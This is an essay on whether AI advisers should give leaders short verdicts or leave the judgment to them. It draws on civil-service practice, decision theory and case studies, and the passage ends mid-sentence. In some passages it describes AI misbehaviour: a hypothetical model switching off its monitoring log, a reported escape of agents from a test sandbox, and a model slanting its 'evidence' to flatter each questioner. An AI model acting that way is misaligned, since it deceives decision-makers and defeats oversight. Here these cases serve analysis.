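# Bottom-line AI recommendations to leaders and the case for keeping judgment human

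## How advice reaches a leader, and what an AI adviser changes

An AI adviser is an AI system that someone consults about a decision a leader will formally make. The leader may be a minister, an agency head or a chief executive. Leaders have little time, and many want advice as a verdict, meaning one course of action to adopt, stated in a line or a page. People disagree about whether an AI adviser should give verdicts at all. The disagreement is sharpest over AI governance and safety, because leaders can rarely find out afterwards whether the advice they received was right.

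One of the few documented cases, a small one, involves Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. In March 2025 New Scientist published questions he had put to ChatGPT, which its reporter had obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked, "Why is AI adoption so slow in the UK small and medium business community?" Willison (2025) confirmed that wording with the reporter in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*. ChatGPT replied with a ten-point list of barriers, according to Villegas (2025) in *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* lists limited awareness, regulatory worries and a lack of government support among them. A government spokesperson said that ChatGPT was no substitute for the comprehensive advice Kyle routinely got from officials.

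Kyle had asked for an explanation, not a decision, but a list of barriers also suggests policies. For example, one barrier on the list was "limited access to funding or incentives", and the fairly obvious remedy is to improve that access. Willison pointed out that no one can tell from the logs whether Kyle glanced at the answer and then talked to experts, or accepted it without question.

### How a minister normally gets advice

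British officials usually advise ministers through a submission, a written paper. *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, says a submission covers why the minister has to decide, several options with their risks and benefits, and a recommendation, with the evidence in an annex. The process can take less than a day. Tracey Crouch, a former junior minister, recalled a conversation in the morning, a recommendation in the afternoon and a decision by the evening. In the Institute's *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, one former political aide estimated that 30 to 50 submissions arrived a day. Another remembered handling about 80 decisions a night by matching each paper to what the minister had said about a similar one months before.

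Ordinary submissions already gave ministers short verdicts before AI, and ministers complain about them. George Eustice, a former environment secretary, warned against the paper with three options, "two of which don't make any sense at all". Greenway (2017), a former civil servant, wrote in *Submissions of authority* that submissions were often closer to a fait accompli than to an argument offered for consideration. Anyone who worries that an AI adviser will crowd out a minister's free judgment should compare it with this existing practice rather than an ideal.

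A human recommendation does have a good deal of argument behind it, though. Greenway lists the people who may have to clear a draft before the minister sees it: the press office, finance, the department's top official, scientists, statisticians, economists and political aides. Some drafts go round for months in "comment wars". Greenway doubted that this slow process produced good decisions, but it does give people with different jobs a chance to object.

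Ministers make decisions on advice from officials. The Institute for Government describes this as officials bringing the expertise and the minister exercising judgement. The minister's decision commits the government, and the minister has to defend it. How much this division means in practice depends on the minister. A minister who signs 80 recommendations without reading them has formally made 80 decisions without exercising judgement on any of them.

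### One decision, four forms of advice

In a hypothetical case, a minister for AI has until six this evening to decide whether to ask a laboratory to delay a new model, due for release at nine tomorrow morning. She has no power to block the release. This week government testers gave the model 200 long computing tasks, and in six of them it switched off the log that recorded its actions. The testers think the model may have been evading scrutiny, or the log may have been badly configured and throwing errors, and the model removed it as it would any other fault. The laboratory believes the second explanation. A rerun on a repaired setup would take three weeks.

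The setting is plausible. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the UK's AI minister, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked how confident the government was in developers' pre-release safety tests and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

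As a verdict, the advice to the invented minister might run:

> I recommend asking the laboratory to wait three weeks while the testers rerun the test. A short delay would do little harm compared with releasing a model that may hide its actions. I have moderate confidence in this recommendation.

An options paper sets out several courses and, in British practice, recommends one:

> Option 1 is to raise no objection. The government keeps the laboratory's goodwill, but if the fault is real, customers will be the first to encounter it. Option 2 is to ask for a three-week delay. The testers get their answer, but the laboratory loses ground to competitors and may refuse. Option 3 is to ask for a release to only a few hundred business customers during the rerun. This takes longer to arrange and leaves some risk. I recommend option 2.

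The evidence-only format gives evidence, uncertainty and consequences, and recommends nothing:

> The model switched off its log in 6 of 200 tasks. Either a faulty log or an attempt to evade monitoring would explain this. There is about a 30% chance that a rerun shows the same behaviour, and about a 70% chance that the laboratory agrees to a delay if you ask for one. The chance of a serious incident in the three months after release is about 2% if the model goes out tomorrow, and about 1% if the laboratory waits for the rerun and fixes what it finds.

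Those percentages are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities of an outcome given that someone takes a certain action or a certain event occurs.

A delayed verdict is a recommendation that the leader sees only after recording a judgment of her own. The minister gets the evidence page with a different last line:

> Enter your decision and your main reason. The recommendation will then open.

The leader types that she will ask for a limited release, because six cases are too few to justify waiting three weeks. Then she reads the AI's recommendation, "Ask the laboratory to wait three weeks", and either keeps her answer or changes it.

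All the forms present the same facts, but they differ in who decides whether one percentage point of risk is worth three weeks of delay and some lost goodwill. In the verdict, the adviser answers that question with the words "costs little", and a hurried reader might not notice that there was a question. In the options paper, the adviser shows the leader the trade-off and then decides for her. With the evidence-only page she has to decide herself, and with the delayed verdict she has to decide before she sees the adviser's answer. Experiments have to show how each form affects real readers.

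A page without a recommendation is not neutral either, because someone still chooses which evidence to include. In the evidence above, that person left out whatever users would gain from having the model three weeks sooner. Presenting evidence without a recommendation does have a precedent in government. Greenway praised the 2050 Calculator, a tool from the UK's former energy department that let ministers choose among more than 20,000 versions of the country's future energy system.

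### What an AI adviser changes

An AI adviser can produce any of the four forms within minutes, on almost any subject, at little cost. Some leaders already use chatbots for advice. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often turned to them for a "second opinion", asking what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, recounts heavier use by Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. He has said that, often for one or two hours a day, he gives a chatbot his unstructured thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks, and repeats the process four or five times.

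Such a leader misses the staff debate. A minister can ask the chatbot for objections, and may get better ones than the finance team would have raised, but that doesn't get the finance team to agree to pay for the policy.

The chatbot also works from the question as the leader frames it. In one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a fictitious policy analyst asked a language model to answer two emails about AI regulation. One came from the office of a centre-left German politician worried about market concentration, the other from the office of a centre-right politician worried about the burden on firms. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's reply to the first was that the evidence better supported strong regulation, and its reply to the second was that the evidence better supported caution about regulation, both with medium confidence.

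This was a small test, and AlgorithmWatch reports that other swaps made no such difference. The emails differed in their stated worries as well as their senders, and the analyst had told the model to be "maximally helpful" to each recipient, which is close to asking it to flatter them. But a minister who mentions her own leanings while asking for a verdict is doing much the same, probably without meaning to. Officials flatter ministers too, but their drafts still have to get past people in the department who don't share the minister's leanings.

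If those people also use chatbots, some of that protection is lost. In AlgorithmWatch's June 2026 guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh advise teams to treat similar answers from several chatbot users as "shared influence" rather than consensus.

A submission leaves a written record of what officials advised and what the minister decided, but outsiders may never see the record of a chat. New Scientist obtained seven of Kyle's questions, but in February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused a request for his entire ChatGPT history (*FOI2025-00038*, 2025). Wildberger's ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister, which leaves it unclear what he did for those one or two hours a day. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that a similar request in Britain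 in 2026 received the reply that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business. Both use AI outside work. Given the German answer, it is hard to know how far to rely on the phrase "ministerial business".

The missing record matters more when the decision is larger. In December 2025, US President Donald Trump reportedly spent hours with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and asked how Venezuelans might react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome his downfall. US forces seized Maduro weeks later. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). In a letter to Trump, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) argued that federal law requires him to preserve such exchanges.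 Without them, nobody can establish whether Grok's answer influenced the decision.

### Why decisions about AI are hard to score

In some fields, an AI adviser's recommendations can be checked against results. *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* (Tavares, 2025) cites an earlier Swedish study in which AI and radiologists together found 20% more breast cancers than radiologists alone. Tavares, who runs an AI platform for policy analysis, argues that public policy deserves tools as specialised as that. Perhaps it does, but ministers have no test of policy advice comparable to the biopsy a radiologist can use to check whether a suspicious patch was cancer.

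The minister decides once and never sees what would have happened had she chosen the other option. Suppose she lets the release go ahead and three months pass without a serious incident. One adviser had put the risk of such an incident at 2%, and a more relaxed one at 1%. The quiet months had a probability of 0.98 on the first view and 0.99 on the second, so they shift the odds between the two advisers by only about 1%. Even a serious incident would only double the odds in favour of the cautious adviser, and telling the two apart from their track records would take far more such decisions than any minister makes. If the laboratory instead delays and the rerun finds nothing, it will call the three weeks wasted. But the clean result does not show that the delay was a mistake, because a 30% chance of a real fault may have been well worth three weeks.

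Some parts of the advice can be checked against what happens, such as forecasts of whether the laboratory will agree to wait and whether the rerun will reproduce the behaviour. An adviser that makes many forecasts of this kind will build up a track record. But forecasts of what would have followed from the option she rejected can't be checked.

The minister's verdict also contains a value judgment in the phrase "costs little". Helming and Marsh give the example of asking a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion in cities. It could recommend congestion pricing as the most efficient option, or public transport because it serves all income levels equally. Both answers are factually defensible, but "best" means something different in each, so no traffic count could settle the choice between them. Similarly, even an adviser with perfect forecasts would need somebody's view of what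 three weeks are worth to judge whether the cost is small.

Officials' recommendations and the minister's own judgment are just as hard to score as AI advice, so the difficulty is not by itself a reason to prefer human judgment.

### Override, deference and automation bias

In all four forms, the minister keeps the final say, meaning she can accept or reject the adviser's verdict. Rejecting it is called an override. If she accepts it, she may be deferring, which means adopting the adviser's judgment in place of her own because she believes it is better. She may also be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. AlgorithmWatch quotes a 2025 paper by Medaglia that divides this bias into errors of commission, in which people accept an AI's finding and disregard contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because they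 assume the system must be right.

Deference and automation bias look identical from the outside, because both leave a signature under the adviser's recommendation. Helming and Marsh want a short record of the prompts, checks and changes, so that a second person can catch rubber-stamping (formal approval without meaningful review). Such a record would show that the minister had checked the recommendation, but whether she was right to trust the adviser depends on how good it is. People who disagree about that want different things from the adviser.

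Some people argue that a leader with one evening to decide needs a single clear recommendation from an AI adviser that she can adopt. Others argue that when nobody can learn afterwards whether the advice was right, the AI should supply evidence and forecasts and leave the judgment to the leader. A third group argues that when the AI judges better than the leader, she should adopt its judgment and seldom override it.

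They disagree on four points: how accurate AI advisers are on the decisions leaders face, whether a human final say improves those decisions or makes them worse, how each format affects its reader, and who is answerable for an adopted verdict. Being answerable here means having to explain and justify the decision, as distinct from being legally liable for its harm.

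## The case for giving leaders a short verdict

The minister has to decide about the new model by six o'clock, and she probably has many other papers to read. People who want her AI adviser to give her a verdict start with her workload. They need to show only that a single recommendation is the most useful thing an adviser can give a busy person, not that the AI judges better than she does, which would be an argument for deferring to it.

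### Attention is the scarce resource

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the classic statement of the attention argument in a 1971 essay. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages of the essay. Simon also argued that most of the cost of a document is the value of its readers' time. He used to suggest that friends work out what the New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

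Simon concluded that a new computer or a new office lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out, so that it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". He said its designers should try to reduce the time a manager spends receiving information, rather than supply everything the manager might need. This rule matters more with an AI adviser, because it can write forty pages about as easily as one.

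Leaders have little quiet time. According to Fortune (2018), Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School had assistants log the time of 27 chief executives in 15-minute blocks for three months. The executives, whose companies averaged $13.1 billion in annual revenue, worked an average of 62.5 hours a week. *CEOs Time Strapped Not Always Time Savvy* (Associations Now, 2018) reports that they had about 37 meetings a week, which took 72% of their working time. That left roughly 17 hours a week alone, 59% of it in stretches of an hour or less. So an executive had about seven hours a week in longer stretches for reading, thinking and everything else. *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules* (Moore, 2018) reports that executives also spent 36% of their time reacting to problems as they came up.

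Ministers may be worse off than executives, judging by the former aide who remembered 80 decisions a night. Porter and Nohria recorded how executives spend their time, but they did not test whether shorter advice leads to better decisions. Experiments in which AI recommendations saved people time come closer to that question. Porter and Nohria also say that executives use the meetings partly to gather the information they need to decide well.

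Simon's argument also supports short advice better than it supports a verdict. The minister could read the verdict from the first section in about ten seconds and the evidence-only page in about twenty-five, and no leader is too busy for the extra fifteen seconds. The verdict mainly saves her the work of weighing one percentage point of risk against three weeks of delay. That helps a lot when she is on the 70th paper of the night, but less with the one or two decisions a month that she ought to clear an hour for.

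Simon's second piece of advice about overload came from his father: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." Some people talk faster than anyone can refute them, and their listeners notice the flaw in the argument only the next day. A minister who signs a fluent recommendation ten seconds after reading it saves attention but leaves herself no time to find such a flaw.

### Completed staff work

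The US Army made it a rule that advisers should do the thinking and hand over the result. In January 1942 the Army and Navy Journal published a memorandum that Colonel Archer Lerch had drafted for the Provost Marshal General, the head of the Army's military police. In *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, Lerch (1942) told staff officers to study a problem and present a solution that the chief had only to approve or disapprove. So many offices have copied the memo that its origin has become a little unclear. *Staff work* (2018), a blog post that reproduces it, mentions a rival attribution to a Canadian brigadier, G.E.R. Smith, who issued it in 1943. Lerch has the better claim, since the journal had printed the memo the year before.

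Lerch let officers consult one another about the details, but not the chief, however perplexing the details were. "He needs answers, not questions," Lerch wrote. They were to study, write and rewrite until they had "a single proposed action", the best they had considered. Usually the chief would receive one document, ready to sign and without comment, and could ask for an explanation. Lerch admitted that this might mean more work for the staff, but thought it gave the chief more freedom because it kept half-baked ideas and voluminous memoranda off his desk.

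Completed staff work has a practical benefit, because whoever drafts the final document has to settle questions they could skip in a page of considerations. In the minister's case, that document would be the letter to the laboratory, ready to send. Its drafter would have to work out whether the testers really can finish in three weeks and what the laboratory should tell customers who expect the model tomorrow. An AI adviser that has to write the letter will face these questions too, and may have to change its recommendation as a result.

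Lerch also wrote that the chief should be able to take the staff's views and "make them his views by simply signing his name". Lerch meant this as a convenience, but the same ease worries people about AI verdicts, because a leader can sign off on the adviser's views without having thought about them. Lerch's chief at least knew the officers and could promote or remove them.

The Army adopted these habits in a war, when speed mattered greatly. Acquisition Talk's *Military staff planning in WWII and after* (2019) quotes the historian James Hewes, who wrote that staff thought a wrong decision based on hasty research was better than a tardy one based on thorough study. Staff had 24 hours to answer special requests from General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, which were called Green Hornets because of their covers. The minister also needs speed, because advice that arrives after nine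 tomorrow morning is useless to her. But she has less reason than a commander to accept more errors in exchange for it, since commanders often discover a hasty mistake within days and can try something else, while she may never discover hers.

Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, in *Tell It Like It Is*, found some support for decisiveness in peacetime. Outstanding executives in the US federal government valued a "bias for action" more than others did. They suggest that "paralysis by analysis" may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink. They had not set out to examine decisiveness, so the finding still needs to be tested. An executive can also be decisive after reading an evidence page.

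Winston Churchill's wartime memo on brevity, unlike Lerch's, did not ask for a single recommendation, and the evidence-only page would have satisfied him. Churchill (1940) complained to the War Cabinet that nearly all the papers they had to read were "far too long", and asked for reports that set out the main points in "short, crisp paragraphs". He thought this would save time and be "an aid to clearer thinking". Open Culture's *Winston Churchill Praises the Virtue of Brevity in Memos to His Staff* (2020) quotes him having to repeat the request in 1951: "In 1940 I called for brevity. Evidently I must do so again."

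American intelligence agencies took the opposite approach to Lerch. Their analysts assess what is happening and what may happen next, but by long-standing doctrine do not recommend policy. Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, traces this rule to the 1940s and to Sherman Kent, a Yale professor who helped found the profession. In the 1950s many policy officials believed that anyone who thought about policy options would pick facts to suit the option they favoured. Gomez, who spent over 20 years in and around US intelligence, thinks the separation made analysts objective but also led to their "increasing irrelevance" to policymakers.

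A supporter of verdicts could take that as a warning that analysts who present only evidence, and never say what to do, may have no readers. But Gomez proposes seating analysts in policy offices, where they would work through the evidence with policymakers instead of issuing verdicts. Gomez cites a 2023 survey in which policymakers said they wanted an active part in the process. Those policymakers would probably not want the role of Lerch's chief, who "merely approves or disapproves".

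### An adviser who commits can be wrong

Lerch ended by telling staff officers to ask themselves whether, if they were the chief, they would sign the paper and stake their professional reputation on its being right. If not, he said, they should take it back and work on it some more.

A short verdict can be checked against what happens next. If an adviser tells the minister to ask the laboratory to wait, somebody can record that advice with its date and review it later. A balanced survey is harder to test, because nothing that happens in the next three months could disprove a statement that there are risks on both sides and that much depends on how the laboratory responds. Supporters of verdicts think a checkable record makes advisers more careful beforehand and lets leaders learn afterwards which advisers to trust.

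The commitment argument works well against vague advice, but it gives no reason to prefer a verdict to a page of specific conditional forecasts. "Ask the laboratory to wait" isn't a prediction, so events can hardly ever show that it was a mistake, as the first section explained. Events can contradict the forecasts behind it, such as the 70% chance that the laboratory agrees, but the evidence-only page contains those same forecasts, with numbers attached. Its author is therefore at least as exposed to correction as the author of the verdict.

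A verdict does commit the adviser to a trade-off, though, and outsiders can check whether it makes that trade-off consistently, even when events can't show whether it chose well. They can ask about the same decision again with a different laboratory's name, or have a politician from another party ask. AlgorithmWatch's test with two German political offices worked like this, and the model's two answers plainly conflicted. If the model had given each office a list of pros and cons instead, it could have tilted them just as much, but the tilt would have been far harder to spot.

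This kind of checking suits an AI adviser better than a human one, because nobody could have asked one of Lerch's officers the same question a thousand times with small changes and compared the answers. But an AI adviser has no career to lose, as the officer did. The company that sells it has a reputation to protect, but the verdicts can affect that reputation only if someone keeps them and publishes how they turned out. Governments have so far been reluctant to release even the questions their ministers ask.

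### What leaders want from advice

Advisers sometimes leave out their doubts because they assume leaders dislike hearing them. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested this assumption in 11 studies with 4,806 ordinary people. Participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice. In two of the studies, they chose between two advisers instead.

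Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes, gave a numerical probability, or called one outcome "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser slipped in a "probably". In later work on numerical estimates, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were generally more inclined to use an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true figure), though some of those differences were not statistically significant.

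If leaders react the same way, the adviser can tell the minister that there is a 70% chance the laboratory will agree, and she won't think less of it. Leaders may react differently, because the participants were forecasting events and did not have to defend a policy in parliament.

Some direct evidence comes from officials, though it predates today's models. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security studied how to present intelligence that analysts had produced partly with AI. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned the research. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented election-security scenario, using made-up output from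 a plausible AI classifier.

The officials wanted a lot of assurance before they would act on AI-assisted intelligence, and trusted it more when ordinary sources backed it up. They were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to work out what caused them. "The model switched off its log six times" identifies an event, but an AI's recommendation depends on a claim about cause and effect, such as "a three-week delay will lower the risk." The evidence is weak, because there were only sixteen officials, they knew that researchers were watching them, and attitudes have probably shifted since. Still, they had doubts about AI's causal reasoning, which a leader who is given only a verdict has to take on trust.

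Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers. Everyone gets an assessment that a non-specialist can follow, and people with more expertise can ask for details of how the AI system performs and where it fails. Leaders could also have a short optional briefing to consider the confidence ratings before very important decisions. The scheme would suit a supporter of short advice, although its top layer is an intelligence assessment, not a recommendation to act.

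Surveys of what policymakers value have produced conflicting results. On Think Tanks' *Should think tanks write policy briefs?* reports that in a 2008 survey, nearly 80% of researchers and policymakers in science and technology valued having the researcher's opinion as well as the findings. Critics said some of the questions were leading. A later survey across Africa, Latin America and Asia found that policy people ranked policy briefs among the least useful sources and preferred sources they could search themselves, such as statistical databanks.

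Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012), in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, who describe both surveys, ran an experiment to find out what an opinion adds. They emailed more than 75,000 people, mostly from development-research mailing lists, and 807 signed up, of whom 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 200:

- One group received a three-page brief on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition.
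- Another received the same brief with an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, a well-known expert who had co-written the underlying research review.
- Another received the brief and the same opinion piece, credited to an unnamed research fellow.
- The control group received a brief on a different subject.

The nutrition brief did little to change the minds of people who already held strong views, though it helped some people with no view form one that matched the evidence. Adding the opinion had no detectable effect on what readers believed, whoever had signed it, but it did affect what they reported doing afterwards.

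Supporters of verdicts can see this result as good news, since a verdict is meant to get a leader to act. I expect it to alarm their opponents, because an opinion that changes what people do without changing what they believe hasn't persuaded them.

The trial is too weak to settle the matter. Only half the participants answered the first follow-up survey, which left the groups too small to detect a modest shift in belief. The trial also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. To check for exaggeration, the researchers asked at the start whether participants knew of an expert who didn't exist, and between 3% and 6% of each group said yes. The underlying research was also inconclusive, so the brief gave readers little to act on. Beynon and colleagues think a brief with firm recommendations might have had different effects.

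### The assumptions inside a short verdict

The main objection to short verdicts is that they leave out the assumptions behind them. The verdict given to the minister depends on a view of why the log went off, a forecast of how much a rerun would help, and a judgment about what three weeks are worth. She can see almost none of this in three sentences.

Supporters reply that a verdict can carry its confidence and the one fact that would reverse it, and still be short:

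> I recommend asking the laboratory to wait three weeks while the testers rerun the test. I am about 70% confident this is the better course. I would drop the request if the log was throwing errors only in those six tasks. The testers can check this before six o'clock.

This improves on the original because it tells the minister which assumption matters most and how to test it, so she can spend her ten spare minutes on one useful phone call. The evidence-only page left her to work out what to ask. Gaertig and Simmons's results also suggest that the number won't put her off. But it means giving up part of Lerch's doctrine, since Lerch wanted the paper to reach the chief without comment.

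The reply works less well when the assumption is a value judgment. The adviser estimates that waiting cuts the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. Leaving aside the laboratory's goodwill, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if a serious incident would be more than 100 times as bad as losing three weeks. The minister may well think it would be, but she can't settle that by phoning the testers. The adviser could include that assumption too, and probably should.

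The recommendation also depends on the forecasts. If waiting would cut the risk only to 1.9%, it would be justified only if an incident were more than 1,000 times as bad as the delay. So at least three things could reverse this recommendation, and an adviser that prints only one of them is choosing which two to leave out. If it prints all three, the verdict is about as long as the evidence-only page, with a recommendation added. The extra lines also have to stay with the advice as it is passed on, and people in government have sometimes dropped them.

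An adviser can't disclose an assumption it hasn't identified. In AlgorithmWatch's test, the model's stated confidence gave neither office any hint that the answer might depend on who was asking.

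## The case for keeping the judgment with the leader

People who want the minister to judge for herself give four reasons. A verdict contains a value judgment that she may not share. An adviser's greater knowledge does not give the adviser the right to decide for her. Short papers tend to lose their caveats as they pass through government. And a leader who never works through a problem may get worse at it. People often treat these arguments as one, but some are much stronger than others, and not all of them count against giving a verdict.

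### How sure is sure enough

The value argument is much older than AI advisers. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. Anyone who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should want to be much surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

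Rudner's point is about how much evidence a person requires before saying yes. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk."

The minister's decision shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose the AI adviser thinks there is a 70% chance that the log was only badly configured, and a 30% chance that the model was evading scrutiny. She can make two mistakes:

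- She raises no objection, and the model really was evading scrutiny. Call the harm F.
- She asks for a delay, and the log was only badly configured. Call the cost of the wasted three weeks D.

Raising no objection is the better choice only if 0.3 × F is smaller than 0.7 × D, so F has to be less than about 2.3 times D. An adviser who thinks F is twice as bad as D will recommend raising no objection. Another who thinks it is three times as bad will recommend the delay, although the two agree about every fact. (The earlier ratio of 100 to one compared the delay with a serious incident, which most faulty releases would not cause.)

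In general, she should act on the harmless explanation only if its probability is above F / (F + D). That threshold is 67% if F is twice D, 75% if F is three times D, and 99% if F is 99 times D.

An obvious reply is that the adviser can report the 70% and stop there. Rudner anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and that accepting any hypothesis involves a value judgment. His argument seems hasty, because an adviser can offer 70% as a rough estimate, or give a range, without declaring the matter settled. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise policymakers. Steele's case rests partly on the form in which scientists have to communicate their results and partly on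 the difference between private and public decisions.

Some value judgments get into the evidence before anyone writes down a probability. Suppose the model, which switched off its log in six tasks, had also paused it for half a second in a seventh. The testers would have had to decide whether to count that, and a tester who worries more about missing a dangerous model would be more likely to count it. So the evidence-only format leaves the minister the largest value judgment, but not all of them. Counting seven tasks instead of six would barely change the probabilities, while changing F from twice D to three times D reverses the recommendation.

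### The Denver bullet study

Denver once tried to separate the facts from the values in a dispute over police bullets. In 1974 its police wanted to replace their standard handgun bullet with a hollow-point one, because they thought the old bullet too often failed to stop an armed attacker. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-point bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them and argued about which bullet was best, a question that mixes up what a bullet does with how much each of its effects matters.

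Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described what happened next in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment*, published in Science in 1976. Researchers split the question in two. Officials and other interested people judged hypothetical bullets, described only by their stopping effectiveness, the severity of the injuries they caused and the threat they posed to bystanders. From these judgments the researchers worked out how much weight each person gave to each effect. Experts separately rated real bullets on the same three scales, without being asked which bullet the police should use. A formula then combined the two:

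> Overall score = (weight × stopping effectiveness) + (weight × low severity of injury) + (weight × low threat to bystanders)

The final calculation gave the three effects equal weight. The bullet it selected was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than the existing one. The city council accepted it.

The study shows that officials can supply weights without becoming ballistics experts, that experts can supply ratings without setting policy, and that dividing the work this way can end a bitter dispute. But Denver was lucky that the new bullet beat the old one on the points each side cared about most, so almost any weights would have favoured the change. The minister has no such option, since everything that lowers the risk also takes time or reduces goodwill. The two roles also weren't completely separate, because somebody chose the three scales, and rating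 the "severity" of a wound involves some judgment about which injuries are worse. The council's agreement doesn't show that the new bullet saved lives, either.

The Denver method also ended with one recommended bullet, which makes it awkward evidence for anyone who opposes verdicts altogether. The value argument objects to a verdict that relies on the adviser's values, and this one relied on weights that officials could see and change. An AI adviser could do the same for the minister:

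> If you think releasing a model that evades scrutiny is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless three-week delay, it makes sense to ask for the delay. Otherwise, it makes sense to raise no objection.

Hammond, Harvey and Hastie argued in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (1992) that scientific information often fails to shape social policy partly because people overlook existing methods for coping with uncertain scientific judgments. Asking a leader how much weight to give each consideration used to require a team of researchers. An AI adviser could do it in a couple of minutes, so a lack of staff or time is no longer much of an excuse for skipping it.

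A harder problem is that the minister may not have a ratio in mind. She might say "twice as bad" if the adviser describes the delay in lost revenue and "five times as bad" if it uses days. The adviser could ask in several ways and show her where her answers conflict. She would then have to think about what she values, which is what supporters of this argument want her to do.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

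The legitimacy argument would apply even to an adviser that never made a mistake. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian, for example, may know exactly what a patient should eat without having any right to choose the patient's meals. Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

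An AI adviser might weaken that last point a little. If it had made thousands of public forecasts and most people could see that they were good, its expertise would be harder to deny, at least in forecasting.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, follows a similar rule that its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C, for example, found that net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero around 2050 in pathways that keep warming to about that level. The report left governments to decide whether to aim for 1.5°C and how to share the cost, so a government that rejected the target could still use the finding.

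This is a good model for an evidence-only adviser, but the IPCC had advantages that the minister lacks. Governments had asked for a report about 1.5°C, so the scientists didn't have to choose which target to study, and they had years to write it. The minister has until six, and if nobody has told the adviser what she is aiming for, it has to guess which consequences she wants to know about.

*From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) argues that AI should complement policymakers' judgment, not replace it. In this view, AI should help policymakers explore a range of possible futures, including unexpected ones, because a single prediction can make the future look fixed when policy could still change it. The paper sets out principles but doesn't test whether policymakers who follow them make better decisions.

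A natural reply is that a leader who freely adopts advice keeps her authority. Estlund's argument is about who may give orders, and a verdict is not an order. The minister accepts recommendations from officials every night, and nobody thinks this puts the officials in charge. If she knows she may reject the AI's verdict, she is still the one deciding.

I think this reply refutes the claim that an AI adviser should never give verdicts. The legitimacy argument is much stronger against a rule that the leader must follow the verdict, or an arrangement that makes refusing it burdensome. Suppose her department asks for a written justification whenever she overrides the adviser, but never when she agrees with it. She is formally free to refuse, but on a busy night she will probably agree. Whether she can properly answer for a decision made that way is a separate question.

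The argument also applies less directly to companies. A chief executive's authority comes from a board, and a board could choose to let an AI system make some decisions without wronging any voters. A minister who oversees AI companies has an extra reason to be careful if one of them built her AI adviser, since it may be biased on questions about AI.

### How caveats disappear

The best-documented case of lost caveats comes from the months before the Iraq war. In September 2002, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. These estimates are the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessments and normally take months, but analysts finished this one in about three weeks. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), the CIA released a public version, the White Paper, one week before Congress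 was due to vote on the use of force.

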